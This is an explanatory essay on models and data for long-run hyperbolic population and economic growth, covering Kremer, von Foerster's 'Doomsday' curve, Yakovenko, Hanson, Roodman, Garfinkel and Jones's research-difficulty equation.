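The model eventually requires population to grow faster than people can multiply. If C is 200 billion, a population of 7 billion must grow at the Amish rate of 3.5% a year, and one of 20 billion at 10%. In a fuller version of the model, Kremer drops the assumption that population adjusts to technology at once. Technology then eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so income per person rises permanently. Kremer adds that people have fewer children at high incomes, as in the demographic transition, so population growth slows even while technology is still improving.

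### Reinvestment in technology

Roodman gives a simple example of how the loop could continue without Kremer's subsistence incomes. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (people's skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, because it is like having two copies of the same economy. Doubling technology as well doubles output again.

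Suppose reinvestment adds one unit to each input for every unit of output. After one generation, all four inputs have gone from 1 to 2, and output is 2 × 2 = 4. In the second generation, each input gains four units and reaches 6, so output is 6 × 6 = 36. In the third, each input gains 36 units and reaches 42, so output is 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output has grown by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

The next table compares this with two other cases. In one, technology stays at 1 while the economy keeps reinvesting in the other three inputs. In the other, technology doubles every generation regardless of how much the economy produces.

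| Generation | Output with reinvestment in technology | Output with technology fixed | Output with technology doubling regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 1,764 | 8 | 240 |
| 4 | 3.3 million | 16 | 4,320 |

With technology fixed, output doubles every generation, so it grows exponentially at a constant rate. More people, machines and education make the economy larger, but they don't raise its growth rate.

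Roodman adds that output could not spiral upwards in this way if technology grew at a fixed rate. This is only partly true of the example. In the last column growth still speeds up, because better technology raises the return on everything else the economy reinvests in. But it speeds up much more slowly than in the first case, and in a continuous version output never reaches infinity at a finite date. For growth to settle at a steady rate, some other input must also not depend on output. In Robert Solow's standard growth model from the 1950s, that input is labour, which also grows at a fixed rate. As Davidson explains, when the number of workers doesn't depend on output, extra machines are worth less and less because workers are already busy with the machines they have.

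The example generously assumes that a unit of output always yields the same amount of technology, which economists who think ideas are getting harder to find would reject. It also assumes that production uses up nothing scarce. In a more detailed simulation, Roodman added natural resources that sunlight replenishes and production depletes. The simulated economy took off about 1,000 years sooner, then ran down its resources and collapsed.

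### Whether everyone adds equally to ideas

Kremer's basic model counts every person as an equal source of ideas. Romer argues that population is the wrong measure. In his model, growth depends on human capital, and an economy with too little of it may not grow at all, however many people it has. Romer also argues that a large home market, such as India's or China's, is no substitute for trade with the rest of the world.

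Kremer accepts that research productivity was low in some poor, populous countries and tests how much this matters. Suppose richer people are more likely to invent things, perhaps because they have more education. If the population rises for some unrelated reason, such as a change in how many children people want, each person has less land and incomes fall. There are more potential inventors, but each is less productive. If land's share of output is a third, total invention falls only if each person's chance of inventing rises faster than the cube of income. If capital can grow too, the chance may have to rise faster than the seventh power of income. A larger population could reduce invention, but only if poverty damaged research severely.

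In the model, this problem mostly disappears over long periods, because population grows only when better technology can support more people. Income per person stays about the same, and so does each person's research productivity. Kremer also warns against comparing countries. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but it could use ideas from around the world and had the skills and institutions to apply them. The relevant population is everyone whose ideas can reach a place, even after a long delay.

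Communication can therefore speed up progress even without population growth. In Kremer's model, technology in an isolated region of 50 million people grows at 50 million times g. If two such regions start to exchange ideas, both can draw on the inventions of 100 million people, and the rate doubles. Before contact, people in the two regions would probably have spent some of their time inventing the same things.

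People in a connected population still duplicate each other's work, so each additional person adds fewer new ideas. But people in a larger population can also specialise more, and the economist Simon Kuznets pointed to the concentration of invention in cities as evidence that contact makes people more inventive. Kremer combines the long-run population record with modern growth rates to estimate which effect is stronger. He finds that doubling the population would multiply the output of new ideas by about 2.3, so the benefits of contact slightly outweigh duplication. This is weak evidence, because he derives the figure from two rough relationships and assumes that both hold exactly.

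Institutions also affect how many people try to invent. A firm that spends 10,000 hours designing a disk drive will never recover the cost if competitors can immediately copy the design and sell drives for what they cost to make. Romer argues that inventors therefore need some way to stop others from freely using their ideas, such as patents or encryption. These protections slow the spread of each idea but lead to more ideas by helping inventors recover their costs.

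Kremer argues that differences in institutions do not undermine the long-run link between population and ideas, as long as those differences are independent of population. That condition is hard to check. Schools, printing and scientific societies spread during the same centuries in which population grew fastest, so a simple comparison of population with technological progress would attribute some of their effects to population.

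Research effort, the effective number of researchers at work, is a better measure than population, and it can grow much faster. If the population doubles while the share of people who do research rises from 0.1% to 1%, the number of researchers rises 20-fold. But the share cannot exceed 100%, so it can't keep rising forever. Once it stops, the number of human researchers can grow no faster than the population.

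## The historical record of population and economic output

Kremer's equations predict that population grows hyperbolically as long as people stay poor and keep inventing things. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) had reported a curve of that shape 33 years earlier and attributed it to communication between people.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The article starts with exponential growth and the logistic curve, which biologists use to account for crowding. The logistic curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

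Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be an exception. Animals that can't communicate well mostly compete with each other, and every new arrival makes the competition worse. In the language of game theory, they play something close to a zero-sum game with many players. People can talk, so they can form coalitions. If the coalitions keep growing, humanity eventually resembles a single player in a two-person game against nature, and an extra person strengthens the team. The growth rate might then rise with the population, which the article expresses as:

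growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. The solution is:

N = K / τ^k

Here τ is the number of years left until the population becomes infinite, and K combines the other constants. If k is 1, this is the hyperbola from the Slate Star Codex illustration.

To estimate the constants, the three engineers collected 24 figures for world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after discarding any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was:

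N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

The end date came out as 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the figures typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The formula also gives the doubling time. The population doubles when τ^0.99 halves, which happens when τ falls to 2^(−1/0.99), or about 0.497, of its earlier value. Doubling therefore takes 0.503τ, or about half of the time remaining. (The article prints 0.445τ, which doesn't follow from its formula and must be a mistake.) When the article appeared in November 1960, 66 years remained, so by the formula the next doubling would take about 33 years.

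Von Foerster and colleagues were impressed by how stable the date was. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve works less well when extended backwards. It gives a conceivable population of 200,000 a million years ago, but puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

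They concluded that technology had always kept up with population and would do so for at least three more generations, so people would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". TIME magazine explained to its readers that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. The article's practical proposal was a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding the population steady by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children, perhaps with heavy taxes on larger ones. (TIME added that von Foerster had three.)

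For about three decades the formula, if anything, predicted too few people. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, wrote that the population was just passing 4 billion, when the formula gives 3.7 billion. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes the population as still ahead of the formula in 1994, although by current estimates both were then about 5.6 billion. After that, the formula's figures quickly rose above the actual population. For the start of 2000 it gives 6.9 billion people, when there were about 6.1 billion. For the start of 2020 it gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the actual population of about 7.8 billion. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people.

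The problem would have been visible much sooner in growth rates. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.99/τ, which is 1.7% for 1968, when the real rate peaked at 2.1%. The formula reaches 2.1% in about 1980, when real growth was already slowing.

The article was controversial from the start. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the exchange that followed in *Science*: two batches of letters in 1961, a reply from von Foerster and colleagues in 1962, and later notes entitled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Much of the argument was between demographers, who forecast from fertility and mortality, and natural scientists, who thought that communication also mattered because it lets people increase their resources. The demographers chose the better variables, since falling fertility took the population off the curve.

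The close fit is also less impressive than it looks. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), an essay by a historian, notes that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and estimates for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty. If the 24 figures lie within about 7% of a smooth curve, they agree far more closely than our knowledge of the ancient world could justify. Several came from encyclopedias and almanacs, and even sources that didn't copy each other may have relied on the same few guesses.

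### The 2025 refit

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise using data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and plotted 1/N against time. If growth is hyperbolic and k is 1, the points fall along a straight line that reaches zero at the date of the singularity.

The points do lie close to a straight line, but only from about 1700 to 2000, and the line reaches zero in 2030. Yakovenko fits the earlier millennia with other curves. From 10,000 to 3000 BC the population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. It then gradually sped up, in a way that Yakovenko describes with a growth rate made up of two parts:

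growth rate = 1/T + N/C

The first part is constant, as in Eden, and the second rises with the population. The two became equal in about 1191, when there were 390 million people. If this pattern had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, and the population would become infinite in 3130. Instead, C fell to about a quarter of its earlier value around 1693, so the same number of people produced about four times as much growth. If this is right, the 2,000 years that von Foerster described with one law actually followed two, and his date of 2026 came almost entirely from the later one.

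After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko allows for this by changing the formula to:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The 32 makes almost no difference long before 2030, but near 2030 it keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The formula therefore has a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of a singularity. The population then falls as quickly as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062, the same as the formula's value for 1998.

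This forecast already looks wrong. The World Bank figures that Yakovenko uses show 8.06 billion people in 2023, and the population has recently grown by about 70 million a year, so it should have passed 8.23 billion by about 2026 without having peaked. Yakovenko does allow that the peak could come a decade or two later. The predicted fall afterwards is even less plausible. Deaths would have to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year, but only about 60 million people now die each year. The curve falls because Yakovenko chose a symmetrical function, and data from before a peak can't test what happens after it.

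The date of the singularity was never very certain either. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 with data up to 2000. Yakovenko notes that all three dates fit the data decently if the exponent k is adjusted to 0.88, 1.01 or 1.14. That 20-year range is wider than the 5.5 years either way that von Foerster and colleagues reported.

### Kremer's million years

Kremer extended the series back to one million BC and tested the prediction that the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. Collins reports in *More people, more ideas* that all the regressions showed a strong correlation between the two.

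*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) reproduces many of Kremer's figures. The table shows the average growth rate and implied doubling time for each of six periods, calculated from these figures.

| Period | Population at start | Growth per year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 3.3 million | 0.001% | 58,000 years |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.004% | 16,000 years |
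| 5000–1000 BC | 5 million | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000–200 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 500 years |
| 200 BC–AD 600 | 150 million | 0.04% | 1,900 years |
| AD 600–1300 | 200 million | 0.08% | 800 years |

Growth clearly sped up over the period as a whole. But it was slower from AD 600 to 1300, when there were at least 200 million people, than from 1000 to 200 BC, when there were at most 150 million. Plagues and the fall of empires could explain the slowdown, but it lasted 1,500 years, so these figures support long-run acceleration much better than they support a steady proportional law.

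Ashraf and Galor (2011) point out that Kremer assumes better technology raises the population, and looks for evidence that more people improve technology. If the first effect were weaker than he assumes, the correlation would be little evidence for the second.

Kremer's other test does not depend on ancient growth rates. When the last ice age ended, about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut several populations off from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that could hold the most people should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans restored contact. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's comparison for 1500. The Old World was the largest region and had the most advanced technology. The Americas came second, with the cities, farming and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, and Australia's hunters and gatherers came third. Tasmania, slightly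 smaller than Ireland, lacked even mainland tools such as the boomerang and bone needles. (Kremer adds that Tasmanians could not make fire, which is disputed.)

Collins explains that Kremer also includes a fifth, even smaller place, Flinders Island, and finds that population density rises with land area across all five. In Kremer's model, higher density indicates better technology. Density on Flinders Island eventually fell to zero. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* reports that the island's people died out mysteriously, while Tasmanian society survived 10,000 years of isolation until colonists destroyed it.

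If size had nothing to do with technology, five regions would line up in exactly this order only once in 120 times. That is fairly strong evidence against pure chance, but weaker evidence for Kremer's explanation, because the regions differ in many other ways. The Old World had more large animals that people could tame and more wild grasses worth planting, and some of that advantage comes from its size, regardless of how many inventors it had. Densities are also uncertain, since nineteenth-century estimates of Tasmania's population before contact range from about 2,000 to 20,000.

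Tasmania may also show how a small population can lose technology. According to Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes*, the people who crossed from Australia 34,000 years ago were sophisticated toolmakers, but by the eighteenth century their descendants hunted with rocks and crude clubs. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this loss in 2004 and linked it to the island's small population of about 4,000. In a small group, a difficult skill can disappear when the few people who have mastered it die before teaching anyone to do it as well. Kremer's equations don't include such losses. Henrich's model still connects population with technology, but it suggests that a larger population helps partly by preserving old ideas. That benefit could level off once a population is large or can write things down.

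### The break in the 1960s

The demographic transition ended the acceleration. It usually starts when better food supplies, cleaner water and vaccines reduce deaths, particularly among children. Families stay large for a few decades, so the population grows very quickly. Then birth rates fall as parents find that more of their children survive, women spend longer in education and contraception becomes available. World population grew fastest in the 1960s, when women had about five children each. They now have about 2.2, close to the family size that von Foerster wanted for the peoplo-stat. China's one-child policy resembled a peoplo-stat, but in most countries couples had smaller families without such a policy.

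The formula could not predict this because it combines births and deaths in a single growth rate. During the transition, deaths fell before births, so the population grew faster than the formula predicted. This seemed to confirm the formula, even though the population was moving towards slower growth.

The next table compares the years in which the population reached one billion and each doubling after that with the years given by the 1960 formula. The date for the first billion is a rough estimate.

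| Population | Year reached | Time to double | Year on the formula | Time to double on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1804 | | 1838 | |
| 2 billion | 1927 | 123 years | 1933 | 95 years |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 47 years | 1980 | 47 years |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 48 years | 2003 | 23 years |
| 16 billion | Not expected | | 2015 | 12 years |

Human population growth was not exponential over the last two doublings, even though they took almost the same time. The growth rate rose for most of the first doubling and fell for most of the second. Annual growth rates clearly show such a turning point, which doubling times can hide.

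The United Nations' 2024 projections show the population peaking in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion, well short of another doubling, and then slowly declining. Yakovenko notes that the 2022 edition gave the peak much less prominence and expected the population to stay at its peak level until 2100. These are the middle scenarios, and they depend heavily on how many children people not yet born will choose to have.

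Exponential forecasts from the 1970s have done badly too. Keyfitz calculated that, at the growth rate of the time, the population would reach about 15 billion by 2050. The United Nations now projects under 10 billion.

### Output and its growth periods

Once incomes began to rise, population was no longer a good measure of what people could do, so several researchers have turned to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. But because most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, GWP estimates for most of history are mainly population estimates converted to dollars, and aren't independent evidence. Roodman's series, for example, starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each.

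AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* examines one such series, by the economist Bradford DeLong. Each time the economy doubled, the amount it added per year was multiplied by about 2.8 to 3.4. Under exponential growth, that amount would only have doubled. The percentage growth rate therefore rose by about 40% to 70% with each doubling of the economy. In the twentieth century, growth fell well behind this trend.

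The economist Robin Hanson thought that history looked more like a series of steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits several exponential curves to DeLong's data, with newer estimates for prehistory. Each curve represents a way of life that grows at its own constant rate. A faster-growing one starts so small that it barely affects the total for a long time, but it eventually dominates.

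In Hanson's first model, world output is simply the sum of the curves. In the second, each pair combines as follows:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old way of life and y is the output of the new one. The switch between them is sudden when a is large and very gradual when a is near zero. When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. Hanson estimates that a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, perhaps because hunting and farming compete for land, while farming and industry help each other more.

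| Way of life | Doubling time (sum) | Became largest (sum) | Doubling time (second model) | Became largest (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The sum needs a fourth curve, with a doubling time of 58 years, that doesn't correspond to anything obvious. Hanson suspects that it only smooths the transition to industry, and he prefers the second model. Both models have an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison unfairly favours Hanson's models, because each has eight adjustable parameters while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

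A better test is whether the models can predict data that weren't used to fit them. Using only figures up to 1900, Hanson's sum of exponentials predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the second model predicts 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The second model has also done poorly since 2000. Its old and new curves are equal in size in 2020, so its growth rate that year is the average of theirs, which is about 5.5% with industry doubling every 6.3 years. The world economy has recently grown by little more than 3% a year.

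Hanson also extrapolates to the next transition. If it speeds up growth as much as the earlier ones did, the second model gives a doubling time of about one to two weeks, while the sum gives anything from a few weeks to four years. These forecasts rest on only two or three earlier transitions, plus the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which Hanson includes as an earlier stage. So a history of separate exponential periods does not rule out explosive growth, but it makes the timing very hard to predict.

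### Growth with random shocks

Roodman returns to a single accelerating process but adds random shocks. The growth rate in this model still tends to rise with GWP, but shocks can push output up or down, and each one affects all later growth. Roodman fits the model to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019 and then simulates alternative histories. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one of the first 20 simulations, while in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000.

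When the model starts from the real GWP of 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. This range leaves out the most important uncertainty, which is whether the model has the right form. Roodman's simpler curve, which has no shocks and is fitted to the same data, puts GWP at $500 trillion in 2037. To reach that level from $73.6 trillion in 2019, the economy would have to grow by nearly 11% a year on average, and so far it has grown at less than a third of that rate.

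Roodman also tests the model by fitting it to the data before each date and comparing its prediction with what happened next. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly between the lowest and highest simulated paths. Instead, GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low. Nineteenth-century growth was faster than earlier history would suggest, even allowing for acceleration and luck, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

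The recent slowdown is visible in doubling times. On estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, extended to the present with recent growth rates, GWP was about $5.3 trillion in 1950, in 1990 dollars. It has doubled four times since:

| Doubling | Approximate time taken | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1965 | 15 years | 4.6% a year |
| 1965–1983 | 18 years | 3.9% a year |
| 1983–2004 | 21 years | 3.3% a year |
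| 2004–2025 | 21 years | 3.3% a year |

Output growth in the latest period was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in the first. Population growth fell by about 0.8 points between the same two periods, which accounts for more than half of the slowdown. Growth in output per person also fell, but by less.

### Whether the early data show anything

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the data are too poor to show steady acceleration before modern times. He traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Book and Sword argues that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas Kremer and many others have used, assumed that population ought to grow exponentially and chose numbers to match. If so, anyone who fits a curve to those numbers partly recovers that assumption. McEvedy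 and Jones admitted that their early figures were hypothetical, but said they had not often just pulled numbers out of the sky.

Whether population growth sped up after AD 1 depends on a guess about how many people were alive that year. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 360 million in 1300. On these numbers, the population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,200 years afterwards, so growth accelerated. If there were 255 million people in AD 1, 50% more than Kremer's figure, the doubling times become about 1,700 and 2,600 years, and growth slowed. The Population Reference Bureau's figure for AD 1 is higher still, at 300 million.

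Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data, including radiocarbon dates, which researchers use to estimate population from the number of datable remains in each period. In these data, population grew in bursts at different times in different regions, often around the time intensive farming arrived, and did not clearly follow a hyperbola. He accepts that growth increased greatly around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks this could have been a one-off change from one kind of economy to another, which would give much less reason to expect growth to speed up again.

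Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too strict a version of the hypothesis. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, where Y is output. If B is 0, growth is exponential. Garfinkel mainly tests the case where B is 1, so that the growth rate is strictly proportional to output, but any B above 0 produces acceleration and eventually a singularity. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, which means an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. He also argued that critics must specify how large and how random the errors are before claiming that one curve fits better than another, because every curve fits if the errors are unlimited. He accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, and that these might all be in the past.

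Garfinkel's own regression on population up to 1700 puts B between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes both exponential growth and moderate acceleration, so even if the population figures are accurate, they don't show which one occurred.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He thought this barely changed the overall case for acceleration, since the data after 1500 are the most reliable and show growth speeding up throughout, a pattern that a few separate exponentials fit badly. Garfinkel answered that growth needn't be exponential during a change that lasts several centuries. He added that part of the growth after 1500 came from the lucky arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

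Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair if it means only that growth was much faster at the end of the record than at the beginning. There is far less evidence that growth accelerated steadily in between. Garfinkel's critique weakens the case for smooth acceleration much more than it weakens the possibility of another jump in growth.

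### One curve, several causes

Even perfect data wouldn't show what caused the growth. Von Foerster and colleagues derived their curve by assuming that people cooperate, and Kremer derived a similar one by assuming that people invent. Yakovenko lists other ways to derive the two-part growth rate that fits the centuries before 1700, including Cohen's model, in which people raise the Earth's carrying capacity. The same equations appear in a model of speculative bubbles, with the price of an asset in place of technology and the money invested in it in place of population. In each of these processes, two quantities raise each other's growth rates, and we can't identify those quantities from the shape of the curve.

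Yakovenko attributes population growth after 1700 to fossil fuels, on the evidence that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost in a straight line with population from 1700 to 2000, by 17.7 parts per million for every extra billion people. But the same pattern would appear if fuel made population growth possible, if more people burned more fuel, or if new technology caused both. The timing also fits poorly, because the faster growth begins around 1693 and most of the world used very little coal until the nineteenth century.

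AI Impacts raises a similar question about output, asking whether growth sped up because the economy was larger or because there were more people. Before 1800 the two rose together, so their effects can't be separated in the long series. They have diverged since the 1960s. If a larger economy were enough to speed up growth, GWP should have kept accelerating, as there was more output to invest in research every year. Instead, GWP growth slowed along with population growth. This is weak evidence that the number of people was the cause, because in the same decades birth rates fell, the recovery from the Second World War ended, and new ideas may have become harder to find.

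## Theory: why each doubling of technology takes longer than the last

In the twentieth century, the number of scientists and engineers in rich countries grew far faster than the population, but technological progress didn't speed up. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones used this fact to reject the leading models of growth, which predicted that more researchers would make technology grow faster. He then changed one of their equations to fit the evidence. In the new equation, a fixed number of researchers takes longer to produce each doubling of technology than the one before.

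### Five times as many researchers

Romer's 1990 model, and similar ones by Grossman and Helpman and by Aghion and Howitt, rest on a simple rule:

growth rate of A = δS

In Romer's model, the level of technology, A, grows at the rate δS, where S is research effort and δ is the productivity of each researcher. Romer assumed that the workforce stays the same size, which makes growth steady. But if the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate permanently doubles. Kremer used the same rule, with the whole population in place of researchers.

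Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested Romer's rule against historical data. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950, and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan had about 120,000 in 1965 and over 400,000 in 1987. Under Romer's rule, American technology should have been improving about five times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Instead, productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

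Growth had been steady for much longer than that. Jones notes that a trend line drawn through US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 would have been too high by only about 5%. Income per person grew by 1.81% a year up to 1929 and by 1.75% a year afterwards. Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth*, which uses later data, gives 1.76% for 1870–1929 and 2.23% for 1929–2007, so growth may have risen a little. Growth also varies so much from year to year that the 1995 tests could not exclude a doubling of the underlying rate, but even a doubling would be far less than Romer's rule requires.

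Counting researchers in all four countries together gives the same result as counting only American ones, because the number rose steeply in each country. The result therefore can't be explained by ideas crossing borders and American growth depending on researchers everywhere.

### Jones's equation

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a version of Romer's model that fits this evidence. Its central equation is:

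dA/dt = δ·S^λ·A^(1−β)

The left side, dA/dt, is the amount by which technology improves per year. A, S and δ mean the same as before.

λ is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.75, they make only 68% more, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect".

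β is idea difficulty, or the "fishing-out effect". It is easier to interpret after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ·S^λ / A^β

If β is 0 and λ is 1, this is Romer's rule. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that a team of a given size achieves. If β is 3, each doubling cuts it to an eighth.

β combines two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, such as computers and microscopes, but they also leave fewer easy ideas to find. When β is between 0 and 1, the first effect is larger in absolute terms, so a team of the same size adds more to technology each year than it used to, but not enough to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. When β is above 1, the yearly additions themselves shrink.

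Economists can't observe A directly, so they usually infer it from productivity. The value of β depends on how they measure technology, so it means little unless the measure is specified. For example, if they measured technology by A² instead of A, the measure would grow twice as fast and its β would be half as large.

### Constant research effort

Suppose that the number of researchers never changes. Multiplying both sides of Jones's equation by A^(β−1) gives:

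A^(β−1)·dA/dt = δ·S^λ

The right side is now a constant. The left side is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. So if technology starts at A₀, after t years:

A^β = A₀^β + βδS^λ·t

A^β rises in a straight line. When A doubles, A^β becomes 2^β times as large, so it has to rise by (2^β − 1) times its starting value. The next doubling starts from a value 2^β times as high and needs a rise 2^β times as large. Because the line climbs at a constant speed, **each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before.**

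When β is 1, A grows linearly and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, as with the population in the first section whose doubling times lengthen. When β is 3, each doubling takes eight times as long as the last. Every case in the table starts at 1% growth a year.

| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth rate after the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | 1% |
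| 0.2 | 74 years | 85 years | 98 years | 0.66% |
| 1 | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years | 0.125% |
| 3 | 233 years | 1,867 years | 14,933 years | 0.002% |

Technology keeps improving without limit in every row, but a β of 0.2 and a β of 3 differ enormously in practice. At 0.2, someone who lived through the first two doublings would hardly notice that the second took 11 years longer.

### Growing research effort

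Now suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate, n. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if S^λ/A^β stays the same, which means that the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. S^λ grows at λn, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives:

growth rate of A = λn/β

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so technology grows r times as fast as research effort. If λ is 1 and β is 3, r is a third. If the number of researchers then grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.33% a year and doubles every 52 years. If it grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.33% a year and takes about 208 years to double.

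At 4% growth a year, the number of researchers rises eightfold in 52 years. If it had stayed constant, the next doubling of technology would have taken eight times as long as the last, because the problem is eight times as hard. With eight times as many researchers, it takes the same time. Technology can therefore keep a constant doubling time, but only because the number of researchers keeps multiplying.

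The economy also tends towards this growth rate, λn/β, on its own. If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and progress slows. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty, and progress speeds up.

These forecasts are less sensitive to β than they look, because the evidence constrains the ratio λ/β better than either number alone. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) uses two pairs of estimates: λ = 1 with β of about 3, and λ = 0.75 with β of about 2. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the two pairs imply technology doubling times of 208 and 185 years. But if the number of researchers is constant, each doubling takes eight times as long as the last with the first pair and four times as long with the second. Both mean a drastic slowdown, but the exact factor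 is uncertain.

The equation can also describe the acceleration before 1800. In Kremer's model, population rises with the cube of technology if landowners receive a third of output. If a fixed share of people have ideas, S^λ then rises with A^(3λ), and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(3λ−β). With λ at 1, growth speeds up for any β below 3. Until the demographic transition, each advance increased the population so much that progress could have accelerated for thousands of years even as ideas got harder to find.

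### Temporary sources of growth

World population growth peaked in 1968, yet US income per person kept growing at close to 2% a year for decades. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains this by dividing US growth since 1950 into its sources.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | Nobody can spend more than a lifetime in school |
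| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Better use of people and capital | 0.3 | Growth from this source ends when nothing is in the wrong place |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | None in the model, as long as population keeps growing |

("Better use of people" includes the decline of discrimination that had kept talented women and Black Americans out of many professions.)

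Only the source of growth in the last row can continue forever. Without the others, growth would fall from 2% a year to about 0.3%, and income per person would take about 208 years to double instead of 35. Davidson considers such a slowdown highly plausible, as growth in the number of researchers falls along with population growth.

The other rows matter so much because a one-off change can affect growth for a long time. Suppose the share of people in research doubles and then stays there. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology ends up 26% higher than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to where it was. Jones calculates that if steady growth is 1% a year and a boost raises it to 2%, growth gets halfway back to 1% in 14 years when β is 3, in 41 years when β is 1 and in 203 years when β is 0.2. A country that keeps raising its research share and its schooling for several decades gets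 repeated boosts, which together can look like steady growth.

Education has already begun to level off. Americans averaged about 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year raises a worker's productivity by 5% to 7%. But since the 1990s, the shares of Americans who finish high school and four-year college have stayed at roughly 85% and 33%.

The share of people who do research is much further from its limit. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people are researchers, or one or two in every thousand. If that share rose by 2% a year for a century, it would still be only about 1%. Jones accepts that the share could keep rising for another 50 or 100 years, so we can't infer much about when growth will slow from the fact that it can't rise for ever.

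The number of researchers is a better guide, and its growth has already slowed in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Research employment there grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology would double every 51 years at the first rate and every 74 years at the second. When China and Russia are included, growth slows much less, from 3.2% a year between 1991 and 2003 to 3.0% afterwards. It is unclear how much Chinese research to count, since some of it has gone into catching up with existing technology.

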